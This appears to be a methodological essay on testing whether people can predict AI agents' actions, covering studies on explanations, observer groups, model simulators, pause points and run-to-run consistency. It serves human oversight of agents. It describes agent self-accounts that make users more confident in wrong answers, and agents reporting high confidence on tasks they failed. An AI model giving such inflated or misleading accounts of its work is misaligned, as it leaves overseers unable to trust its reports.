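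Overall, people got 65 per cent of the messages right online and 35 per cent in the museum. The participants were different people, and museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The results still suggest that testers should try out a signal where people will encounter it. A red badge on an agent's icon might mean that it has stopped, that it needs approval or that it is about to delete something. A tester should ask people what the badge means as well as what the agent will do next, because a wrong prediction could come from misreading the badge or from misjudging the agent.

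### When an explanation only adds confidence

The main danger with an agent's own account is that it can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows how this can happen. Another 12 people each judged whether eight of an agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. People saw the ordinary Magentic-UI trace for four answers and a new display for the other four. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence. The researchers wrote these additions but followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick.

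People judged 73 per cent of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77 per cent with the new one, a difference of only two answers out of 48. Their average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 out of 7. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose much more, from 3.64 to 4.82.

The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two additional correct judgements with the new display were about right answers, so it did not help people catch any more errors. With the ordinary display, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones (3.64 against 5.05). With the new display, that difference disappeared (4.82 against 4.71). The sample is very small, and the rise in misplaced confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. People could also use the browser to redo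 the task themselves, which may have made the displays matter less.

In the second study, 12 people tried three other displays, and their comments suggest why people accept wrong answers. Many found the agent's process reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a process that looks reasonable is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly, and a fluent account is likely to describe such a process.

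*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* asked people to predict single answers rather than an agent's actions. The 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

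Some explanations helped because they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the second question. Others led people to abandon a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Everyone predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the question again.

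People also remain highly confident when they have missed something in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the tasks where they had left a hidden defect unresolved.

Testers can check whether an agent's account of its actions helps people predict its behavior by comparing predictions made with and without the account. They stop the same trace at the same point for everyone and randomly decide who also sees the account. Everyone writes down a prediction and rates their confidence in it. If both accuracy and confidence rise, the account is probably useful. If only confidence rises, the account is making people surer than they should be. A third group could read a plain list of the same actions, at about the same length, to show whether any benefit comes from the agent's account or just from having more to read.

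An average over all runs can still hide the danger. Suppose that an agent does what its account suggests in nine runs out of ten, and that without the account people correctly predict 60 per cent of both these runs and the rest. With the account, they correctly predict 90 per cent of the runs in which the agent does what the account suggests, but only 10 per cent of the others. Their overall accuracy rises to 82 per cent, so the account looks like a success. But when the agent does something else, such as deleting a folder that the account gave no reason to worry about, accuracy has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent, and people may be more confident than before.

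## Choosing the observers, human or model

Predictability depends on both the agent and the observer, so a score means little unless the tester also reports who made the predictions. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, gives the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it drives anywhere. An engineer who works with Fetch will expect both moves, but a visitor may find them pointless.

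Suppose the agent on the shared drive deletes last year's video exports. The team's video editor expects this because she knows the software can produce them again. The office manager doesn't know this and expects the agent to archive them. If 80 per cent of editors and 40 per cent of office managers predict the deletion, a test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 60 per cent, which describes neither group. A test with nine editors for every manager would give 76 per cent for the same agent.

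### Who will rely on the prediction

The decision that the test should inform determines whom to recruit. I would distinguish at least four kinds of observer:

| Observer | What they know | Question about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | The request, but not how this agent works | Can people use the agent without training? |
| Regular user | The request and the agent's habits | Can users leave it alone yet, and does an update undo what they have learned? |
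| Domain expert | How a specialist would do the task | Can a specialist reviewer foresee a bad approach in time to stop it? |
| Bystander | Neither the request nor the agent | Can a colleague who comes across the agent's work tell what it is for? |

Bystanders have to infer the agent's goal, so their scores measure legibility and can't be compared with the other groups' predictions. The other three groups can overlap. A video editor may have used the agent every day for a year or may never have seen it, so a tester should record experience with the task separately from experience with the agent.

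Recruiting regular users can make the agent look easier to learn than it is, because people who found it baffling may have stopped using it. A fairer method is to start with newcomers, randomly choose how many recorded runs each of them watches, and then test everyone on new runs.

### Learning how HERB moves

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) measured how much people learn from watching a robot. They used HERB, the two-armed robot from their earlier experiments. They asked 25 people to learn how it moved by watching videos of it reaching for a bottle at 13 places on a table.

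Participants took the same test before and after the videos. In each of six situations, they saw a picture of HERB at rest, imagined how it would reach for the bottle, and described the movement. They then watched three clearly different reaches and chose the one they had expected, or "none". They never found out which answers were right.

Participants' accuracy rose from 62 to 77 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking one of the three reaches at random. Accuracy did not rise for the two bottle positions that were missing from the videos. However, each kind of situation had only 50 answers, and the improvement did not differ significantly between kinds. Participants were fairly sure that the videos had helped them predict HERB in new situations, rating this 5.76 out of 7 on average.

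In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa made HERB's motion less natural by changing the cost function so that the robot moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, the opposite of how people reach. The 24 participants improved from 34 to 48 per cent. The gain was about the same for both motions, at 14 or 15 percentage points, but people who watched the natural motion started and finished much higher. They already expected most of what HERB did, while the other group expected a natural reach and the videos only weakened that expectation. When the natural reach was among the options, 48 per cent of that group still chose it after the videos, and 43 per cent chose the motion HERB would make.

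The comparison is not quite fair, because the first group did not have the natural reach as a tempting wrong answer, and the harder test may explain some of the gap between 77 and 48 per cent. People did no better after practising with 21 examples instead of 13, and did slightly worse with 29, although Dragan and Srinivasa warn that this drop may be due to chance.

The closest equivalent of natural motion for a software agent is probably working as a competent colleague would. People might soon learn to predict an agent that archives files before deleting anything, but if an agent starts with whichever folder the server lists first, they may keep expecting a more sensible order even after many runs. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test should include some tasks unlike any the participants have watched, because users will eventually give the agent unfamiliar tasks.

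Familiarity can also make people careless. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real HERB as they thought was safe. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer, and eight of them were now too close. The increase in the number standing too close was not quite significant (p = 0.06), but Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people cautious. A tester could check for similar carelessness by asking regular users which actions they would let the agent take without approval, and comparing their answers with how well they predict those actions.

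### Complex algorithms that people can predict

An agent can be complex and still be predictable to people. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can predict an algorithm if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if its underlying concept readily comes to mind, and compact if people can treat what it does as one idea. Aligned here means only that the algorithm applies the concept as the person would.

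The study tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw posts that one algorithm had ranked very high or very low, with no explanation of how it worked. After practice questions with feedback, participants predicted which post in each new pair the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

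People predicted the algorithms that met all three criteria with an average accuracy of 85 per cent, and the others with 54 per cent. The two groups did not overlap, since accuracy was 79.6 per cent for the least predictable algorithm that met all the criteria and 61.6 per cent for the most predictable of the others. An algorithm's complexity made little difference. People could predict one that used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate how well each post was written, but could hardly predict one that only counted first-person pronouns, because few of them thought of pronouns.

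The table shows one ranking that failed each criterion, with an invented equivalent for the agent on the shared drive.

| Criterion | A ranking that fails it | An agent that might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Puts posts with the highest share of commas first | Deletes files in the order of hidden identification numbers |
| Compact | Favours good or bad writing, depending on whether the post has many likes | Deletes large files in some folders and small ones in others |
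| Aligned | Looks for "caring" posts, but often misjudges them | Deletes "old" files, but counts from the day someone last copied them |

The theory is partly true by definition, because people's predictions can hardly be wrong if they have worked out the right concept and the algorithm applies it as they would. The more informative finding is that, working from examples, 61 per cent of participants whose algorithm met all three criteria described it mostly or completely correctly, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for the other algorithms.

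Whether an agent meets the criteria also depends on the observer. Popowski and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that finds posts allowed under US hate speech law. A specialist in free-speech law may see this as one idea, while other people see a jumble of rules. Likewise, a video editor may think of "anything we can export again" as one category of file, while an office manager may see only a strange mixture. A tester should decide whether the agent meets the criteria for a particular group before seeing that group's predictions. Otherwise, the tester can too easily explain any low score by saying that the agent must have failed one of the criteria.

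Someone can predict an algorithm correctly without understanding it. One participant put shorter posts first and got 87 per cent right, although the algorithm compared likes, retweets and views. The ranking by writing quality agreed with a ranking by politeness on 85 per cent of pairs, so people could predict well by assuming either one. On the shared drive, someone who thinks the agent deletes the oldest files will predict it well as long as the oldest files are also the largest.

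The criteria probably also apply to the rule an agent uses to choose between files. The accuracy figures are much harder to apply to a whole task. Participants chose between two posts that the algorithm had ranked very differently, and the algorithm never changed. An agent has more than two options, and its next action depends on the result of its last one. Errors also accumulate, so someone who predicts each of ten choices with 85 per cent accuracy, with independent errors, will get all ten right only about 20 per cent of the time.

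However, errors may not be independent. Participants who had fully worked out the algorithm were right 97.5 per cent of the time, which would give them a 78 per cent chance of getting ten choices in a row right. The average of 85 per cent combines these people with others who had only a rough idea. For a long task, the number of observers who have worked out the agent's rule may therefore matter more than the observers' average accuracy at each step.

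### Predicting an AI and a person at the same game

An earlier experiment suggests that people may not notice when an AI is harder to predict. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, had 119 students play a video game that involved landing a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first 50 to 75 per cent of recorded landings, 20 by a human player and 20 by an AI, and predicted whether each would succeed. The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. The researchers chose recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

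The human player usually steadied the ship above the middle and then came down, while the AI tended to land outside the flags and slide across the ground into place. Students predicted the human's landings about nine percentage points more accurately than the AI's. The gap was similar whether or not the students knew who was flying, so it probably came from the AI's style rather than from attitudes to AI.

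Kandul and colleagues note that students predicted the landings of both players better than chance, which they took as 50 per cent. But 60 per cent of the landings succeeded, so a student who answered "success" every time would have been right 60 per cent of the time. Among students who knew whether the AI or the human was flying, the published figures imply an accuracy of about 59 per cent for the AI and 68 per cent for the human. Judged against the 60 per cent baseline, watching most of the AI's landing did not help these students predict the outcome.

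The students thought they had predicted both players equally well. Those who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. This suggests that domain experts may not predict an agent well, particularly if it does the job in an unusual way. It is weak evidence about real experts, though, because the students had played only 30 rounds and most had never managed to land. They also predicted only whether the players would succeed, not which actions they would take.

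### GPT-4 as the onlooker

Testing four groups of people on hundreds of pause points would be slow and expensive, but a language model could be used as the observer instead. The model could predict either what the agent will do or what a person would expect the agent to do. A model that is very good at predicting the agent may be a poor substitute for an office manager who is often wrong.

Verma and colleagues tested the September 2023 version of GPT-4 on the second job. They wrote 20 short descriptions of robots and asked GPT-4 whether a human observer would find each robot's behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately hard to read. In one, the Fetch robot picks up a block that it must take either left or right, then moves one step left, which makes its behaviour legible. One hundred people answered the same questions, with 20 people for each of five settings.

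At first GPT-4 seemed to answer much as people did. Part of the evidence was a statistical test that found no significant difference between the overall distributions of answers. With so few situations, such a test could easily miss a real difference. It also does not show whether GPT-4 and the participants agreed about the same situations.

The researchers then added details to the descriptions that should not have affected the answer, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent". These details made GPT-4 less accurate for all four kinds of behaviour. In another version, they stated that the observer could not see the robot, so the right answer was "can't say". GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations.

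People did much better than GPT-4. Twenty new participants watched videos of the real Fetch, and 90 per cent correctly called its movement legible. With a label too small to read, 85 per cent still did. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75 per cent correctly answered "can't say". This comparison covers only one of the 20 situations, so it shows less about people than the other tests show about GPT-4. The researchers also report that GPT-4 kept changing its answers when they repeated a question, but they show this at the model's most random setting, where changing answers are to be expected.

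GPT-4 is now an old model, and nobody appears to have repeated the robot test on newer ones. The closest retest uses stories about people. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of the kinds of altered story that GPT-3, an earlier model, had answered wrongly. They tested several models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

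The newer models handled most of the changes. On five of the seven kinds, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70 per cent without it. On the other two, every model except GPT-5 scored zero, and GPT-5 got half marks on one of them. In one of these stories, someone leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes out, and another person moves it to a suitcase. Claude treated this as a standard false-belief puzzle and answered that the first person would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues argue that the mistake is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene, presumably because the flower would be in plain view.

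There were only two stories for each kind of change, and none involved a robot or an agent's trace. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on a wider range of research, similarly concludes that language models match people on static tests of reasoning about beliefs, but that the link between their representations of beliefs and how they plan actions breaks easily. A good score on such stories is therefore not enough reason to trust a model as an observer of an agent at work.

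### Simulators that bypass the explanation

In Hong and Roth's comparison of explanations, one language model, the simulator, predicted another's answers. Researchers call this automated simulatability. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that simulators can often predict well without the explanation.

The tasks involved sorting texts into classes, such as working out someone's profession from a short biography. The first model had got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. But on several sets of texts, simulators scored above 70 per cent when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They must therefore have matched at least 40 per cent of the first model's errors without any information about how it worked.

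Adding explanations usually improved the scores only slightly. In one case, one explanation linked dentists with teeth and dental degrees, while another linked them with professors and scholarship and counted this against "dentist". The average score was 71.2 per cent with either explanation. Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mostly solve the task themselves, because this is easier than working out what another model would do. Telling them to simulate the other model generally lowered their scores.

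Hiding the class names created a different problem, because simulators that saw only labels such as "Class 1" needed the explanations to work out what each label meant. The researchers then added a fake explanation that only revealed the class names. It scored higher than every real explanation of the same type, although it contained no information about how the first model made its decisions.

The simulators were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so larger ones may behave differently. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so the results don't prove that the simulators didn't use them.

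Even so, the same shortcut seems likely with AI agents. A simulator that reads an agent's comments about the shared drive may just work out how it would free the space. If it runs on the same language model as the agent, it may well choose the same files, for reasons that would not occur to any human user. The agent would then appear more predictable than it is, and researchers might wrongly attribute this to its comments.

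A tester can check whether a simulator uses the agent's comments as people do by giving both the simulator and people the same pause points with the comments, without them, and with comments from an unrelated run. If people's answers change but the simulator's barely do, it is not using the comments as people would. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several simulators and including more cases where the model being predicted made an error. For an agent, the equivalent of an error would be a point where it did something that a sensible alternative agent would not have done.

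### Checking a model observer against people

A model observer can have the same average accuracy as people and still be a poor substitute. In this invented example, most people predict correctly at 60 of 100 pause points, and so does the model:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 35 | 25 |
| Most people wrong | 25 | 15 |

The model and the people are both right or both wrong at only 50 of the 100 points. If their results were unrelated, they would still match at about 52, so this model would not help find the moments when an agent surprises its users.

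Matching earlier findings is also not enough to show that models can stand in for human observers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where people had shown none. A tester who compared two displays using only model observers could easily see a benefit that real users would not get.

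I would therefore use a model observer only after a check like this one:

1. Choose a random sample of the pause points and collect predictions from several people at each. They should belong to the group that the model is meant to represent, because a model that matches video editors may not match office managers.
2. Give the model the same display, question and answer options that people had, and nothing from later in the run.
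3. Compare the answers at each pause point, including which wrong answers people and the model chose. Use the agreement between people as the yardstick, since a model can't be expected to match people who disagree with each other.
4. Add irrelevant details, as Verma and colleagues did, and see whether the model changes its answers when people don't.
5. Decide before looking at the results how much disagreement is acceptable.

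*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) can help with the third step. It offers a statistical test for whether a model can replace human raters, based on a modest number of items that people have rated. The test assumes that the same people rate every item, which is hard to meet here because each person can see a given run only once and nobody will sit through hundreds of runs.

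*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human answers for each item and swaps one of them for the model's answer. The model passes if the answers in the mixed group agree about as well as those in the all-human group. About 100 items were often enough. Both methods are for rating and labelling, so using them for predictions about an agent would mean adapting them.

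Agreement between raters is also not the same as accuracy, so a model that passes can still be right more or less often than people. Hullman and colleagues recommend combining human and model answers statistically instead of treating them as interchangeable. In the simplest version, the model makes predictions at all 1,000 pause points, and people make predictions at a random 100 of them. If the model is right at 74 per cent of the 1,000 points, and at the shared 100 it gets 70 per cent and people get 58 per cent, subtracting the 12-point difference from 74 gives an estimate of 62 per cent for people across all 1,000.

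This correction works only if the 100 points are a fair sample, and it is worthwhile only if the model tends to be right where people are right. With a model like the one in the table, the corrected figure would be less certain than the human answers alone. That figure also applies only to the group as a whole. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends using model estimates only after they pass a check against people, and warns that passing does not validate simulations of individuals. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) notes that models standing in for research participants have tended to be too positive and to predict individuals poorly.

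A model that has not passed the check can still be useful for trying out a test. It may reveal a confusing question or a missing answer option before anyone pays human participants. A tester should then confirm any important result with human participants.

A pass applies only to the combination that the tester checked. If the developer changes the agent's language model, the agent may do things that were not in the human sample. If the observer model changes, its answers may change even for old traces. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers also depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, the response format and the persona assigned to the model. The tester should repeat the check after any of these changes, with some new pause points and new human answers. People's expectations change too, and someone who was new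 to the agent at the first check may be a regular user by the next update.

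## Sampling tasks, runs and pause points

A team testing its agent has to choose which requests to use, which runs of each request to show, and where to pause each run. Each choice can raise or lower the score considerably, even with the same agent and observers.

### Requests people actually make

The best source of tasks is the log of past user requests. A tester can sort these requests into broad kinds and draw at random from each, so that the sample includes rare kinds. Requests that went badly should stay in the pool.

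Tasks written for a demonstration usually spell out what the user wants, but real requests often don't. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six language models ten times each on 19 office tasks with simulated tools. Agreement between repeated runs on the details passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, was 0.72 out of 1 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for vague ones, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Only four of the tasks were vague, but the difference was large.

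Demonstrations also favour tasks that the agent does well, which tend to be the ones it does the same way each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models used search tools to answer 200 questions ten times each. The models were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on questions where they used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65 per cent where they used four or more. Some of this gap reflects how hard the questions were. Neither study asked people to predict anything, but an agent that varies less should be easier to predict, so demonstration tasks probably make it look more predictable than it is in daily use.

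Real requests involve real files, so the tester needs consent from the user who made the request and, on a shared drive, probably from colleagues whose files the agent may open. People with sensitive files are more likely to refuse, so the tester should report how many refused and for which kinds of task.

Running the agent on a cleaned copy of the drive is safer than blacking out names in the finished trace, which can remove details the agent responded to. To make the copy, the tester can replace names and contents with invented ones, keep the file sizes, and shift every date by the same number of days so that old files stay old. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical benchmark made in a similar way, from real patient records with altered timestamps and newly generated identifiers.

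### Recorded runs and live work

With a recording, every observer sees the same evidence, and the tester can restart the agent from any point. But people recruited to watch a recording have nothing at stake and may not know the files. A user interrupted during live work knows the files, though each live moment happens only once, and asking for a prediction may make the user watch more closely than usual.

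A live prediction can also change what happens next. If the user expects the agent to archive the old video exports and then sees it is about to delete them, they will stop it. The tester should therefore score the prediction against the action the agent proposed, whether or not the agent carried it out.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend sending every action with outside effects through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot disable. This would be a convenient place to ask for predictions, because the checkpoint could hold the action until the user had written down what they expected, then display it. Recordings are probably better for most of the test, with fewer live pauses to check that real users predict about as well as people watching recordings.

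### Where to pause

Most of an agent's actions are routine, so pausing after every tenth action would mostly test people on routine ones. Some methods for speeding up agents depend on actions being routine. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes systems in which a smaller model predicts the agent's next action and starts it early. In *Speculative Actions* (2025), a model given three guesses correctly predicted an agent's next request to an outside service up to 46 per cent of the time, even though a search worded differently counted as wrong.

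Suppose a run has 60 actions, and observers correctly predict 90 per cent of the 54 routine ones but only 40 per cent of the six that could do damage. Evenly spaced pauses would give an average score of 85 per cent, which is a poor measure of how well observers predict the actions a user worries about.

A better test would pause before actions that are irreversible, reach outside the task, spend money or change permissions. On the shared drive, these might include emptying the recycle bin, opening another team's folder, buying more storage or making a private link public. Pan and colleagues make a similar argument about AI testing in general, that random tests may rarely reach the conditions that carry most of the risk. The tester should also pause at a random sample of other moments, because observers would soon learn to predict a drastic action, such as a deletion, if every pause came just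 before one. The scores for the two kinds of pause should be reported separately.

Choosing pauses by what happened next creates another problem. Suppose that from a certain point, the agent archives the exports in 80 per cent of runs and deletes them in 20 per cent. A tester who searches the recordings for deletions will find only the unusual runs, and will mark the sensible answer, "archive", as wrong every time. It is better to choose moments when the agent could do damage, whether or not it does, such as when it first has both a list of old files and permission to delete them.

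Some agent actions are hard to predict but matter little to users. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a program to predict the next step of agents looking for the files relevant to a software problem. Its top three guesses included the correct step 58 per cent of the time when the step needed no file or search term, 19 per cent when it named a file path, and 3 per cent when it used a new search phrase. Few users care how an agent words a search, so a test that required the exact phrase would understate how predictable the agent is in ways that matter.

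He and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the outcome depended mainly on the task and much less on the individual step. This is a reason to spend a limited budget on more tasks instead of more pauses in each run.

### Restarting from the same point

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may act differently when it repeats a task. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Across ten repeats at temperature zero, the share of tasks one agent solved ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent. But Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical runs on their own equipment when they removed the randomness, so each team has to check whether its own set-up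 gives identical runs.

To measure variation at a pause point, the tester restores the saved state, lets the agent continue, notes its next action and repeats. Suppose that in 20 restarts the agent archives the exports 16 times, deletes them three times and asks the user once. An observer who knows only the shared state can't do better than to answer "archive" every time, and can expect to be right about 80 per cent of the time. This limit is the ceiling:

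ceiling = the largest value of P(action | state at the pause)

Observers may beat it by luck in a small test, but not in the long run. Mehta calculates the same kind of figure for final answers, as the share of runs that give the most common answer.

For a restart to be valid, He et al. require the saved record to contain everything that the agent's next choice depends on. If the agent has shortened its history to save space, for example, the tester needs the shortened version. The same action must also return the same result each time. He et al. checked this by repeating 100 actions three times each, and the results always matched.

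Each restart also needs a fresh copy of the drive, because files deleted in one run would be missing from the next. The copy has to respond as the real drive would, because an agent that receives a false confirmation of a deletion may act differently afterward. The medical benchmark reported success for every readable order, including some that the real record server would have rejected.

The tester also has to decide when two actions count as the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that comparing raw text exaggerates the differences between runs, while comparing only pass or fail hides them. They ran each of 50 medical tasks five times with identical inputs. With the larger of their two small models at its more random setting, 43 tasks produced medical orders, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. The benchmark still marked all five runs as failures in 22 of those tasks.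 *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) offers an automatic alternative that compares the meaning of the agent's actions at each turn.

On the shared drive, two different commands that delete the same exports could count as one action, but deleting a different folder would have to count as a separate action. The same rule has to apply when calculating the ceiling and when scoring the observers' answers.

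The ceiling also depends on the question. If an agent picks at random which of two folders to empty first but always empties both, the ceiling is 50 per cent for "what will it do next?" and 100 per cent for "how will it finish?".

Runs of the same task often diverge early. In Yagubyan's short tasks, 60 per cent of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps. Restarting the agent from a late point in one recording would miss the other routes it might have taken, so the tester should record several complete runs of each task and choose among them at random.

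### How many restarts, and at what cost

A handful of restarts gives only a rough estimate. This table shows the uncertainty when the most common action makes up 80 per cent of the restarts. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula that also works for small samples:

| Restarts | Times the agent took the most common action | 95% interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
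| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Small samples also tend to overestimate the ceiling. If an agent is equally likely to archive or delete, the ceiling is 50 per cent. But in ten restarts, the more common action will make up 62 per cent of them on average. One solution is to use half of the restarts to identify the most common action and the other half to count how often that action occurs.

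A tester who needs only the average ceiling over many pause points can restart the agent just twice at each. Let A be the share of points at which the two restarts take the same action. Apart from sampling error, the average ceiling lies between A and √A, because the chance that two restarts match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the actions. That sum is at most the largest probability, which is the ceiling, and at least its square. If an agent archives 80 per cent of the time and deletes 20 per cent, the chance of a match is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which puts the ceiling between 68 and 82 per cent.

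He et al. ran 1,901 continuations in 12.7 hours, or about 24 seconds each. At that rate, 20 restarts at each of 100 pause points, or 2,000 in total, would take about 13 hours. Mehta estimates that three complete runs on a simple question cost 3 to 15 cents, so 2,000 individual runs would cost roughly 20 to 100 dollars. Running longer tasks to the end would cost far more, but estimating the ceiling for predicting the next action requires only one more step per restart.

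### Erratic or merely unfamiliar

The ceiling can distinguish two agents that look the same if the tester reports only how often observers were right. These figures are invented:

| | Ceiling | Observers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 55% | 50% |
| Agent B | 95% | 50% |

Agent A is erratic, and observers already predict it about as well as anyone could, so training them or improving the display would hardly help. Its developers would have to make it behave more consistently or have it ask before it acts.

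Agent B does nearly the same thing every time, but it isn't what people expect. Watching more runs might help people predict it, as it did with HERB, but might not if the agent follows a rule that wouldn't occur to anyone, like that of the algorithm that ranked posts by their share of commas.

### Consistency across whole runs

Rabanser and colleagues, who published their reliability measures in February 2026, repeat whole tasks instead of restarting from a pause point. They run each model five times on every task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for simulated customer service. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives their current results for 15 agents, where 1 means perfectly consistent:

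| What they compare between runs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent succeeds | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| The mix of action types | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| The order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Resources used, such as time and money | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Across repeated runs, agents are more consistent in the kinds of action they take than in the order they take them. The ceiling on prediction accuracy is therefore probably higher for "which kinds of action will it take?" than for "what will it do next?".

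None of these scores is itself a ceiling. A task's success score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so older success scores are not comparable with current ones.

The newest models tested date from mid-2026. On the general-assistant tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so agents may vary more in ordinary use.

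Their "predictability" score measures how well an agent detects its own failures. After each task, they ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded and compare its answer with the result. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the two, so an agent that reports 90 per cent confidence on a task it failed loses 0.81 on that task. Scores range from 0.43 to 0.84. The agent with the second-highest score, 0.82, scores 0.67 for repeating its actions in the same order, which is below the median.

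### Why computer-use agents vary

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent, which ran on GPT-5, solved about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36 per cent every time. To find out why, the researchers changed one condition at a time and estimated how often an agent would solve a task three times in a row:

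| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |

Clearer instructions raised the success rate for all three models, but the researchers wrote those instructions using the scripts that marked the tasks, so some of the gain probably came from telling the agent what the marking required. In a separate test on three smaller models, removing the randomness made two of them more reliable and the third less reliable.

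These figures measure success, not how often an agent took the same action. A tester who wants to isolate the agent's own variation should still keep the screen identical between restarts, even though only Claude became significantly less reliable when the screen looked slightly different. Since real screens change, a few runs with cosmetic differences would show whether the result holds outside the test.

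### When to repeat the test

Pan and colleagues warn that test evidence may no longer apply once a team changes the model, instructions, tools or workflow. In the Princeton results, even rephrasing the tasks without changing their meaning reduced agents' accuracy to between 76 and 96 per cent of its original level.

An agent with memory can also change without an update. The plans based on earlier runs, which work a little like memory, made GPT-5 more reliable but Claude less reliable. A tester should save the agent's memory with each trace and repeat the test regularly, for example every few hundred tasks.

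The easiest first check after a change is to restart the new version from the old pause points. The tester should compare the actions as well as the ceilings. If the old version archived the exports in 80 per cent of restarts and the new one deletes them in 90 per cent, the ceiling has risen, but users who learned to expect archiving will now usually be wrong.

If the new version's actions differ from the old version's no more than the old version's differed between runs, the earlier human predictions probably still apply at those pause points. The new version may never reach those points on its own, though, so the tester should also run it on some tasks from the beginning. If its behaviour has changed, the tester needs new predictions, including some from people who knew the old version.

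## Scoring the predictions, with a worked example

In this invented study, a team tests its agent on 12 tasks, including clearing space on a shared drive. The 40 observers have never used the agent. For each task, they read the request, watch the start of a recorded run and predict the agent's next step at one pause point. Of their 480 predictions, 312 (65 per cent) are right.

The 65 per cent figure means little by itself. People may have understood the agent, the answer options may have been easy to choose between, or anyone could have predicted what the agent would do without watching it.

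### Six measures

| Measure | What it rewards | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from listed next actions | Recognising the right action | The list suggests actions the observer had not considered |
| Free-text prediction | Thinking of the action unprompted | The score depends on how strictly someone marks it |
| Stated probabilities | Knowing how likely each action is | Some formulas reward exaggeration |
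| Time to a correct answer | Early recognition | Caution looks like confusion, and a lucky guess looks like insight |
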